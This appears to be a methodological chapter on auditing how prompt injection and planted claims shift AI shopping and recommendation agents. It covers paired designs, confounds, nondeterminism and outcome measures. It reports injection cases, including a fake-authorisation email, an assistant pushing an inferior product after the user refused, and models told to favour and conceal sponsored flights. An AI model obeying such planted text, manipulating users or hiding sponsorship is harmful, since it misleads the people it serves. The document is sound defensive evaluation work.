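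Models differ in how susceptible they are to claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy from businesses, tested fake endorsements, false signs of popularity and prompt injection as separate conditions. The frontier models of the time largely resisted the fake endorsements and false signs of popularity, but two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, paid more to businesses that used them. These results may look more reassuring than Paeng's partly because they measure payments to businesses, while Paeng's measure whether a product is ranked in the top two.

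Google DeepMind researchers also separate the two routes, putting hidden instructions in one class and emotional or authoritative framing in another, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. Real attacks don't always fit into just one class. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. One was an ordinary-looking work email that mentioned a recent meeting and stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. It worked in half of the tests with one user request. The statement about authorisation is phrased as a factual claim, but its only purpose is to direct the assistant, so removing the instruction would also remove the claim.

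An injected instruction can also work using only true facts. In one of Wang, Wang and colleagues' conversations, a software company asked to publish a thank-you note the user had sent its support team. With clean content, the user declined and the assistant drafted a refusal. With the injection, the assistant recommended agreeing. When the user refused, it pointed out that the company would accept a personal credit that didn't name the user's employer, and asked the user to reconsider. The user refused again. The company did offer that option, but it was the company, not the user, that had instructed the assistant to argue for it.

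Neither rule works alone, so an audit should report both differences where the wording of the injected text allows. In the laptop example, the differences are 3 points for the instruction and 5 for the claims. The 3-point difference is a security failure however good the laptop is. The 5-point difference is a problem if the claims are false or incomplete, which someone has to check by other means.

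### A paired test with a neutral arm

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a carefully paired comparison in their main experiment. They wrote 36 families of decisions about shopping, travel, software and organisational matters, used 12 for development and tested on the other 24. Each family had two user profiles and a version for each of the three levels of target quality. The test families therefore gave 24 × 2 × 3 = 144 blocks, and each block ran once in every arm. The researchers recovered runs that failed for technical reasons, but never reran one because the target had lost.

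In one task, the assistant must recommend an API gateway, software that manages requests to an online service. In the version where the target is the worst option, it takes 154 hours of engineering work, compared with 134 and 140 for its rivals, and has weaker monitoring and documentation. In the neutral run, the assistant recommends a rival and marks the target "Not recommended". In the injected run, it recommends the target, explains how it suits the user's existing setup and offers to prepare the configuration. The simulated user accepts.

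The neutral arm is close to a claims-only comparison because the provider could not change the facts about the target, so the assistant could already read about the target's real strengths in that arm. The match isn't exact because the injected text was also presented as official guidance from the platform, which is a false claim as well as an instruction. The researchers also don't say whether the neutral text was the same length.

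Acceptance of the target rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in PARE, 47.0 in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim, and it rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. When the target was the worst option, no simulated user accepted it in any neutral run. With the injection, acceptance ranged across user models from 50% to 90% in PARE, 13% to 58% in TGL and 17% to 29% in ProPerSim. The researchers then tried five other assistants with GPT-5 as the user. Acceptance rose in all 15 combinations, with average gains of 27.9, 32.9 and 26.7 points, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-5.

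In all three environments, they also tested the partial versions of the injection, with personal fit or follow-up help, and a version that only kept the assistant's attention on the target. The table gives the share of runs in which the user accepted the target, with GPT-5 playing both roles.

| Provider's text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Focus on target | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
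| Focus and personal fit | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Focus and follow-up help | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

The parts interact, much as the claims and the instruction did in Paeng's experiment. In PARE, adding the offer of help to the focus on the target lowered acceptance by about 10 points, but adding it when the personal fit was already present raised acceptance by 8 points. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant, the offer of help was the more effective addition in PARE. Every injected arm includes the direction to focus on the target, so none of them isolates the effect of favourable claims.

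Length alone had little effect on acceptance when the researchers replayed 43 saved proposals. Expanding the proposals from 446 words to 970 raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, or from 24 proposals to 26. Proposals that got the user's required configuration wrong failed every time, even at 567 words. This is some evidence against the idea that the injection works simply by making the assistant write more. However, the replay lengthened what the user read, not the planted text that the assistant read, so it can't replace a neutral arm of matched length.

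The experiment used simulated users and synthetic tasks, and a language model scored the conversations, with some human checking. The researchers ran each condition through the 144 blocks only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the experiment.

### Noise among the neutral arms

In each environment, the researchers ran the neutral arm six times, once for each simulated user. The assistant was GPT-5 every time, and the user decided after the assistant made its proposal, so the assistant's recommendation rates should differ mainly by chance across the six runs.

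| Environment | Lowest neutral rate | Highest neutral rate | Typical range if every run were an independent coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 41.0% | 45.1% | 10 points |
| TGL | 45.8% | 49.3% | 10 points |
| ProPerSim | 31.9% | 38.9% | 10 points |

The last column assumes that each choice is a flip of a weighted coin that lands on "recommend" at the environment's average rate. The actual ranges of 4.1, 3.5 and 7.0 points are all narrower, probably because all six arms used the same 144 blocks and the assistant's choice depended mostly on the task. In any run, it would usually pick a target that was clearly better and pass over one that was clearly worse.

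The spread gives a rough estimate of how often the assistant would change its mind. If it recommends the target in block $i$ with probability $p_i$, two runs of that block disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The variance of the overall rate across $n$ blocks is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ divided by $n^2$. Writing $s$ for the standard deviation of the neutral rates, the average chance of disagreement is therefore

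$$d = 2ns^2$$

With $n = 144$, this gives about 8% in PARE, 5% in TGL and 17% in ProPerSim. Six rates per environment are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower. If the user model affected the assistant's proposal, part of the spread would not be noise.

Any two of these neutral arms form a set of accidental placebo pairs, since neither contains an injection. The largest difference between two of them is 7 points, in ProPerSim. The gains from the full injection are far larger, but an 8-point shift like the one in the laptop example would be only one point larger.

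Acceptance rates varied much more. In TGL's neutral arms, the assistant recommended the target about equally often to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Opus accepted it in 1.4% of runs and Gemini in 35.4%. A gap that large reflects a difference between the simulated users, so a second pass with the same user would probably not close it, but it would show directly which of the 144 recommendations change under identical conditions.

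## Keeping everything else the same: matching and confounds

Suppose the evaluator in the laptop example does all the neutral runs in the morning and all the injected runs in the afternoon, and a rival shop raises its prices at noon. The agent will recommend the seller's laptop more often in the afternoon even if it ignores the planted text. The price rise is a confound, something other than the injection that differs between the arms and affects the recommendation. More runs would not help, because every afternoon run has the same higher price.

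Some differences between the arms are as likely to favour one as the other. This noise makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, and extra runs reduce it. Confounds do bias the estimate, so an evaluator tries to remove them or, where that is impossible, to randomise them across both arms so that they become noise.

### What can differ between two runs

| Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
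| Target's position in a list | Use the same order in both runs of a pair and a new random order for the next pair |
| Changes to live pages, such as prices or stock | Serve saved copies, or do both runs at the same moment |
| Date and location | Give both runs the same date and send their requests from the same network |
| Memory of earlier tasks | Restore the agent to the same saved state before every run |
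| Cached results | Give each run an empty cache and record the text the agent received |
| Silent model updates | Request a fixed model version and alternate the arms |
| Random sampling by the model | Run many pairs |
| Variation in the provider's computers | Alternate the arms and include pairs with no injection |

A cache, which stores earlier responses to save time, can hide a real effect. If the neutral run goes first and the cache then supplies the neutral page to the injected run, the agent reads the same text in both runs and the measured shift is zero.

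Researchers who study search engines faced most of these problems years ago. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) compared the results that Google and Bing gave to accounts differing in one feature. All the accounts sent each query at the same moment, from the same part of the network and to the same server address, because different data centres sometimes returned different results. Earlier queries also affected the results. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the chain in Hawaii. This carry-over disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between queries, but waiting would not solve the problem for an agent with long-term memory.

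### Positions, badges and prices in ACES

List position needs particular care because shopping agents respond to it strongly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this with ACES, a mock online shop where the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one. The researchers took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, and generated 500 random versions of the page per category. In each version, they shuffled the products, put a "Sponsored" badge on one to four of them, gave one of the others an "Overall Pick" badge, and randomly changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

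Because chance decided where each product appeared, the better products were no more likely to be at the top. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of position from that of quality. They used a conditional logit model, in which the probability that the agent buys product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Here $U_j$ is the sum of a constant for the product itself and a contribution from each of its features. If a feature has coefficient $\beta$, the agent is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to buy a product with it as an otherwise identical product without it.

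| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column (against fourth) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column (against fourth) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
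| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was $e^{1.224} \approx 3.4$ times as likely to buy a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's share from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The effect of column position differed between models, so no single spot on the page is neutral for all of them. Position effects persisted when the agents were told to ignore position, and also when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot.

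Counterbalancing controls for the target's position on the page. Both runs in a pair use the same shuffled page, and the target appears in every position equally often across the pairs. Badges and prices are counterbalanced the same way. The measured effect is an average over positions, which is usually what the evaluator wants, though an injection may well work better at the top of the page than at the bottom.

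Audits should also rotate which seller is the target, because an audit with a single target could find a large effect or no significant one. In another ACES experiment, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, without inventing features. The researchers picked that product at random from those the agent had bought at least once, and compared its share of purchases over 200 runs with each description. On average, the share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. But three quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no statistically significant change, while an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

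### How a delay can produce a false shift

That experiment reused the same shuffles for both descriptions, but all the runs with the new description came after those with the old one. That order is safe only if the model doesn't change between the two sets of runs. Allouah and colleagues tested this assumption for their main experiment by running it in early August 2025 and again in late September. The top-row coefficient barely changed for Claude (1.224 to 1.250) or GPT-4.1 (1.045 to 1.076). For Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 0.344 to 0.659, even though the model's name, the prompt and the shop were the same. Each Gemini estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

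Now imagine an audit of Gemini with all the neutral runs in August and all the injected runs in September. The target is always in the top row. In August the agent buys it in 30% of runs, the other top-row products in 20% and the bottom-row products in 50%. By September the new coefficient has multiplied the weight of every top-row product by $e^{0.659-0.344} \approx 1.37$. If nothing else has changed and the injection does nothing, the target's share is now

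$$\frac{0.30 \times 1.37}{0.30 \times 1.37 + 0.20 \times 1.37 + 0.50} \approx 0.35$$

The audit would show a shift of about five points, more than half the size of the real shift in the laptop example. With 2,000 runs per arm, the false shift would be statistically significant.

Counterbalancing would remove most of this error, because the target would appear in the bottom row in only half the runs. But a model's preference for a brand or a price could also drift, and shuffling the page wouldn't correct for that. The general remedy is to interleave the arms by doing the two runs of each pair at the same time, or back to back in random order. An update halfway through the audit then affects both arms about equally. The update may still change the size of the injection's effect, so the evaluator should also compare the pairs from before and after it.

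Silent updates are common enough to plan for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and none at OpenAI's 19. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which implies about a 7% chance that a given endpoint changes in any month, if changes arrive at a steady rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many were real changes to the model, and the two providers that replied to the researchers' questions would not share details. The detection threshold was strict, so the study probably missed smaller changes.

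This check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, cheap enough to run alongside any audit, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that uses only the model's outputs. It finds prompts whose answers change a lot when the model changes even slightly, then sends those prompts repeatedly. Evaluators should also save any version information that comes with a response. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI, for example, provides a system fingerprint field for tracking changes.

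Announced replacements can have larger effects. While the ACES researchers were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row coefficient rose from −0.071 to 0.586, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 points.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In principle, two identical requests should then produce identical answers, so a single pair would be enough.

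In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though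 in a separate speed test a similar setup took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. An evaluator can make the same change when running an open-weight model, but not as a customer of a hosted one.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, the model in Rashidi's main experiment, gave a different output about a quarter of the time on exact repeats at temperature zero. This kind of variation affects close choices most. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent picks a laptop 30% of the time, that choice could easily depend on a token in that range.

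Some models also ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own service rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, while the same requests succeed through OpenRouter but the setting has no effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts the setting but ignores it. An evaluator could therefore report results "at temperature zero" that came from ordinary random sampling.

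Temperature zero would be a poor choice for this kind of audit even if it made the model perfectly repeatable. Suppose the recommendation depends on one token, with a 30% probability for the seller's laptop and 70% for a rival. An injection that raises the seller's laptop to 38% doesn't change the recommendation at temperature zero, because the rival is still more probable, while one that moves a different laptop from 49% to 51% flips every answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's more general warning that temperature zero can bias an estimate or make it less precise. In one of Miller's examples, the variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

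The evaluator should use the temperature that real users get and repeat each task many times. However, repeats of one task give little evidence about other tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that if every rerun gives the same answers, counting the reruns as independent makes a result look more significant with each rerun, even though the reruns add no information.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, uses several of these precautions. Its experiments compared methods on the same day with paired random seeds, fixed the model version where the provider allowed it, took three samples per episode, and repeated the test on an open-weight model.

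### When the two runs take different paths

The ACES agents make one choice from one page. An agent that browses for itself may respond to the planted text by searching for the laptop by name, opening a favourable review and never reaching the rival's page. By the time it answers, it has read different material in the two runs. The injection causes some of that difference, and some is ordinary noise, since the agent can also read different pages in two neutral runs.

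In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had trouble keeping matched runs comparable on live websites. They wanted to know what happens inside a model when it invents a button that isn't on the page. To make matched pairs, they took steps where the agent had chosen a real action and removed that action from the list of options. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases, and the runs diverged so much that the researchers considered them incomparable after a single step. This prevents a step-by-step comparison of the model's internal workings, but an audit can still work because it only compares how often the agent recommends the target when it starts with the injected text in its path and when it starts with the neutral text.

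Restoring the balance afterwards by comparing only runs that visited the same pages can remove the effect the audit is meant to detect. For example, if the injection works entirely by getting the agent to open a glowing review of the laptop, this comparison would hide its effect.

| | Neutral text | Injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that open the review | 40% | 56% |
| Laptop recommended, if the agent opened the review | 60% | 60% |
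| Laptop recommended, if it did not | 10% | 10% |
| Laptop recommended overall | 30% | 38% |

The injection caused the entire overall shift of 8 points. Yet an evaluator would find no difference when comparing only the runs that opened the review, or only the runs that didn't. Adjusting statistically for the pages visited would fail for the same reason.

Adjustment can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose the agent already leans towards the laptop in 30 of every 100 runs and recommends it in only those runs, whatever it reads. In the neutral arm, it opens the review in those 30 runs and 10 others, so 75% of the runs in which it opens the review end in a recommendation. The injection makes it open the review in another 30 runs, which lowers this figure to 43% (30 of 70). The injection therefore seems to make a recommendation less likely, although the agent recommends the laptop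 in 30% of runs in both arms.

The safe comparison keeps every run in its assigned arm, even if the agent never opened the page with the injection. The pages the agent visited are still worth recording because they help explain how a shift happened.

Influence through later steps appears to be common. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) gave a small Qwen model 1,000 questions to research in a fixed index of Wikipedia. They then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent included her name in its next search and found the answer. About 36% of the documents had this kind of indirect effect. Deleting one made the run worse on a combined score of answer quality, next search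 and number of turns, even though the document did not help a model that was given only that document and the question. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers could not make the model perfectly repeatable.

The replay method is also useful for audits. The evaluator saves a run just before the agent opens the seller's page, then continues it several times each with the injected text and the neutral text. Everything up to that point is identical, which removes the noise from earlier steps. The result applies only to runs that reach the page, so the evaluator has to multiply it by the share of runs that do to get the overall shift. If half of all runs reach the page and the shift among them is 16 points, the overall shift is 8 points.

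### Frozen and live environments

A frozen environment consists of saved pages, a fixed search index and recorded tool results. It guarantees that a page has the same contents whenever either run opens it, apart from the planted text, though the two runs may still take different paths. Any remaining difference between the arms must come from that text or from the model and its provider. Other evaluators can also repeat the test later with the same pages.

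A frozen environment contains only the pages that evaluators chose to save in advance. If the injection sends the agent to an unsaved page, the agent gets an error, so errors will be more frequent in the injected arm. These errors are a side effect of the test and could cancel out a real shift in recommendations. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running both arms a few times beforehand and saving every page that either arm tries to open. ACES avoids the problem by giving the agent no further pages to open. As Allouah and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out much of real shopping, and their coefficients describe the final choice, not the search before it.

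Live websites include that search, along with pop-ups, slow pages and results that depend on the visitor's location. They also change without warning, and the evaluator usually can't edit them. Planting a test injection on a public page would be irresponsible because other people's agents might read it. A safer method is to route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the web, which can insert the injected or neutral text into the page. The evaluator should then start both runs at the same moment, as the search-engine researchers did with their queries.

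For most audits it makes sense to measure the shift in a frozen environment and then repeat a smaller number of pairs on the live web. If the live shift is much smaller, the agents may be failing to reach the injected page, or other material on the web may be outweighing it. Agents could also behave differently in an artificial shop if they recognise it as a test.

### Placebo pairs

In a placebo pair, neither run contains an injection. The evaluator labels one run "injected" at random and analyzes the pair in the same way as the real pairs. Any average shift across the placebo pairs must come from chance or from a flaw in the audit.

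The search-engine researchers included a duplicate account in each experiment for this purpose. One test compared encrypted and unencrypted Google searches. Two encrypted browsers with the same setup returned almost exactly the same links, with an average overlap of 0.998 (1 means identical), but the order of the links agreed less well, at 0.88. For an encrypted and an unencrypted browser, the figures were 0.95 for overlap and 0.79 for order. Without the duplicate, the whole drop in order agreement from 1 to 0.79 might have looked like an effect of encryption, when more than half of it was noise. The smaller drop in overlap was nearly all real. Because the amount of noise depends on the outcome, an audit that measures both selection and emphasis needs a placebo result for each.

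Evaluators can also use batches of placebo pairs to set the threshold for a finding. Chauvin and colleagues similarly compared each of their unmodified models with itself 1,000 times to learn how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. If the audit's target false alarm rate is 5%, about one placebo batch in 20 should show a "significant" shift. One clean batch is weak evidence that the audit works, because a badly flawed audit could pass once by luck.

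The placebo runs need the same schedule as the real ones. If the neutral runs take place in August and the injected runs in September, placebo pairs run entirely in August will not show any drift between the two months. A placebo pair with one run in each month would reveal it.

### One employer or two

Researchers who send out job applications disagree about whether each employer should get both versions. Gaddis describes paired testing, in which the same employer receives two or more of the applications, and non-paired testing, in which each employer receives only one, chosen at random. Pairing can have statistical advantages because both applicants face the same employer and vacancy, but similar applications may make the employer suspect a test, which may change how the employer behaves.

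Another objection to pairing is that the two applicants compete. Suppose an employer would interview either Greg or Jamal if only one of them applied, but has a single interview slot left. If both apply and the employer picks Greg, the paired study records a difference that the non-paired study would not. Both results are correct, but the paired study measures who wins a direct contest, while the non-paired study measures how each applicant fares against the usual competition. The distinction matters most when an employer has few other applicants.

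This choice is much easier with an agent because the evaluator can reset the agent before every run. The audit then gets the benefits of pairing, often including a smaller sample, without raising suspicion or adding a competitor. The seller's laptop still competes with the other laptops on the page, but it does so in both arms.

The paired design depends on the two runs sharing no memory. Each run needs a separate conversation and must not have access to anything the other writes to a saved profile, shopping basket, file or search history. If the evaluator can't reset a hosted assistant's memory, the non-paired design is safer. In that design, the evaluator gives each new account one randomly chosen version of the task and never uses the account again.

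Putting both versions of the page into one conversation changes the experiment, because the agent can compare them and easily spot an instruction that appears in only one of two otherwise identical pages. It might then warn the user or mark the seller down, which it might not do if it saw only the injected page. Such a test can show whether an agent notices planted text when it also has a clean copy. Real users' agents almost never have a clean copy, so the test doesn't estimate the recommendation shift.

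## Measuring recommendation, emphasis and omission

A paired audit produces two sets of written answers, and the evaluator has to turn them into numbers before comparing them. Suppose the user in the laptop example asks the agent to compare three machines and recommend one. The target is the seller's laptop, the Alder, and its rivals are the Birch and the Cedar. The table shows six measures the evaluator could take from each answer, with invented results.

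| Form of shift | Measure | Neutral text | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Alder is the first choice | 30% | 38% |
| Selection | Alder is in the top two | 55% | 61% |
| Selection | Alder's average rank | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Emphasis | Answer mentions the Alder first | 34% | 45% |
| Emphasis | Alder's share of the words about laptops | 33% | 41% |
| Emphasis | Answer praises the Alder without reservation | 20% | 29% |

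### Selection and emphasis

First choice is usually the best single measure of selection, because it is closest to what the user will do next. If an answer has no first choice, for example because the agent says it depends on the budget, the run stays in the total and counts as not choosing the Alder. Wang, Wang and colleagues followed this rule in their experiments on provider-written text. They also required a clear, current recommendation, so an answer that only mentioned or compared the target didn't count as choosing it.

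Counting how often the Alder ranks in the top two reveals an injection that lifts it from third place to second. Average rank uses the whole ranking, but the evaluator needs a rule for products the agent leaves out, such as placing them last.

If the number of products varies between answers, counting mentions is misleading, because one place in a list of three is worth more than one place in a list of ten. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for asking models the same brand question many times, uses a brand's share of the recommendation slots instead:

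$$\text{share}_b = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{n_{b,p}}{N_p}$$

Here $P$ is the set of questions, $N_p$ is the number of slots in the answers to question $p$, and $n_{b,p}$ is the number that go to brand $b$.

It also helps to record whether the agent mentioned the product at all. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) recommends evaluating coverage and selection separately, since a model can fail to recommend a suitable product either because it never mentioned it or because it mentioned it but preferred another. An injection could affect either coverage or selection.

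Even searching for a name can give wrong results. In one dataset that Żatuchin reanalysed, the original search ignored capitalisation and word boundaries and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, presumably because it matched words like "they" and "money". A corrected search found EY in 437. A name search also can't distinguish "buy the Alder" from "avoid the Alder".

To measure emphasis, a program can record the order in which the agent mentions the laptops and calculate the share of words about each one. The order of mention can differ from the ranking, since an agent can open with the Alder and end by recommending the Birch. The Alder's share is the number of words in sentences about the Alder divided by the number in sentences about any of the three laptops. Measuring praise and hedging requires judgement, so the evaluator writes a scale that describes each level, from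 "advises against" to "recommends without reservation". Counting words like "may" and "might" is easier, but it would wrongly count "you may love this laptop" as a hedge.

A graded scale can pick up shifts that a yes-or-no measure misses. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the search results with pages that promoted a particular brand. A language model recorded whether each answer recommended the brand and scored how far the answer moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full movement). The researchers then subtracted the score of a clean run. Under the most effective attack, which used three fake pages that cited one another, 359 answers still didn't recommend the brand, but 54 of them (15%) moved at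 least 0.3 towards it.

Some of those movements could be noise. In the same study, instructions hidden in a page almost never produced a recommendation, yet 2.5% of those answers moved just as far. If 2.5% is roughly the noise level, most of the 15% is real, although a yes-or-no measure would count all of those attacks as failures.

### A checklist for omissions

Omission is the hardest form to measure, because every answer leaves out nearly everything an agent could say about a laptop. Before the runs, the evaluator needs to write a final list of material facts, which are facts that could reasonably change the user's choice. An evaluator who wrote the list after reading the answers could pick facts that happened to be missing from the injected arm, and could find an "omission" even in placebo pairs.

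Suppose the evaluator lists six drawbacks, three of the Alder and three of its rivals, all from pages that the agent can reach in both arms. Two people, who don't know which laptop is the target, score how much each drawback matters, and the evaluator uses their scores to match the two sets of drawbacks on importance. A drawback counts as present if the answer conveys it in any wording. For short battery life, "lasts about five hours" and "won't get you through a working day" count, but "decent battery life" doesn't. Here are some invented results.

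| Drawback | Neutral text | Injected text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: battery lasts five hours | 80% | 58% | −22 |
| Alder: memory cannot be upgraded | 62% | 44% | −18 |
| Alder: reviewers report hinge faults | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| **Average for the Alder** | **64%** | **44%** | **−20** |
| Birch: weighs 2.4 kg | 78% | 72% | −6 |
| Birch: loud fan | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Cedar: dim screen | 54% | 46% | −8 |
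| **Average for its rivals** | **64%** | **56%** | **−8** |

The 20-point fall for the Alder overstates the problem. The injected answers may simply be shorter, and a shorter answer drops facts of every kind. The fall for the rivals estimates how much brevity alone would remove, so the evaluator subtracts it:

$$D = (T_{\text{injected}} - T_{\text{neutral}}) - (R_{\text{injected}} - R_{\text{neutral}})$$

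$T$ is the average for the target's drawbacks, and $R$ is the average for its rivals' drawbacks. In the example, $D = T - R = -20 - (-8) = -12$ points, so 12 of the 20 points are specific to the Alder. Economists call $D$ a difference in differences.

The subtraction assumes that brevity would have affected both groups equally. Matching the facts on importance and on how often the agent mentions them in the neutral arm makes this more plausible. A shorter answer that drops a fact appearing in 50% of neutral answers will probably still include one appearing in 98%.

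$D$ can still mislead. If the injection makes the agent write only about the Alder, the answer no longer mentions the rivals' drawbacks, so $R$ falls sharply while $T$ stays the same. $D$ then becomes positive, as though the injection had made the agent more candid about the Alder. If the injection instead makes the agent attack the rivals, $D$ becomes negative even though the answer omits nothing about the Alder. The evaluator should therefore report the changes in $T$ and $R$ alongside $D$, and check the share of words given to each product.

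### Comparing only the runs that recommend the target

Comparing praise for the Alder only in runs that recommend it is not a sound test of whether the injection makes the agent praise it more warmly. The injection changed which runs recommend the Alder, so the groups with and without the injection contain different tasks. This is a conditioning error, like the earlier one of comparing only the runs that opened a favourable review.

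Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the error can be large in a test in the PARE environment, with GLM 5.1 as the assistant and GPT-5 simulating the user.

| | Neutral text | Injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommended the target | 43.8% | 97.9% |
| User accepted the target, all runs | 35.4% | 56.3% |
| User accepted the target, only runs that recommended it | 81.0% | 57.4% |

The injection raised acceptance by 21 points across all runs, but acceptance seems to fall by 24 points among runs that recommended the target. Splitting the runs by the target's quality explains most of this contradiction.

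| Target compared with its rivals | Accepted, neutral text | Accepted, injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Comparable | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| Worse | 0% | 31.3% |

With neutral text, the assistant probably recommended the target mainly when it was a good option, and the user usually agreed. With the injection, the assistant recommended it almost every time, including when it was the worst option, and the user rejected more of those recommendations. The changed mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the lower acceptance rate, because acceptance of the better targets also fell by 12.5 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore use acceptance over all runs as their main outcome and warn that the conditional rate compares different subsets.

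Measures of praise can mislead in the same way. If the injection adds many lukewarm recommendations in tasks where the Alder is a poor fit, the average warmth of a recommendation can fall even though the agent describes the Alder more favourably in every task. To avoid this, the evaluator can score the warmth of every run, with a rule for answers that don't mention the Alder, or can record whether each answer praises the Alder without reservation, counting answers that don't mention it as "no".

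Asking the agent for a paragraph on each laptop would also fill the gaps, but it changes the task and could remove the effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models whose system prompts told them to favour sponsored airlines. The models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in 47% of runs. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1%. It fell to 2% when the user asked for the cheapest flight without a table, so the table itself may have contributed little.

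### Who scores the answers

A person or a language model has to judge praise, hedging and most of the checklist. If scorers can identify the answers from the injected arm, they may look harder for bias in them, so the evaluator should hide which arm each answer came from and shuffle the answers.

A scoring model should see only the final answer, because the full transcript includes the injected text and the model may obey it. If the answer quotes the injected or neutral text, the evaluator can replace the quotation with a placeholder. Warnings about a suspicious page reveal which arm an answer came from, so it makes sense to cut them from the scorer's copy and count them separately.

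Maier and colleagues found by accident that stray text can greatly distort a measurement. They were measuring how often models mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship. At first, their scoring model also saw the tested models' private reasoning, which quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the operator's instructions. The scoring model counted this as disclosure and reported concealment in 3% of cases, whereas the study they were reproducing had found about 96%. In another failed attempt, a strict length limit cut off a scoring model before it gave a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%.

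After fixing these problems, Maier and colleagues had three models score the same 1,000 replies for each of two experiments. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| What the reply did | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Kappa between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 65% | 71% | 47% | not reported |
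| Raised the sponsored flight unasked | 43% | 47% | 42% | 0.78–0.84 |
| Described it more favourably | 33% | 45% | 23% | 0.53–0.64 |
| Concealed the sponsorship | 5% | 34% | 33% | 0.14–0.56 |

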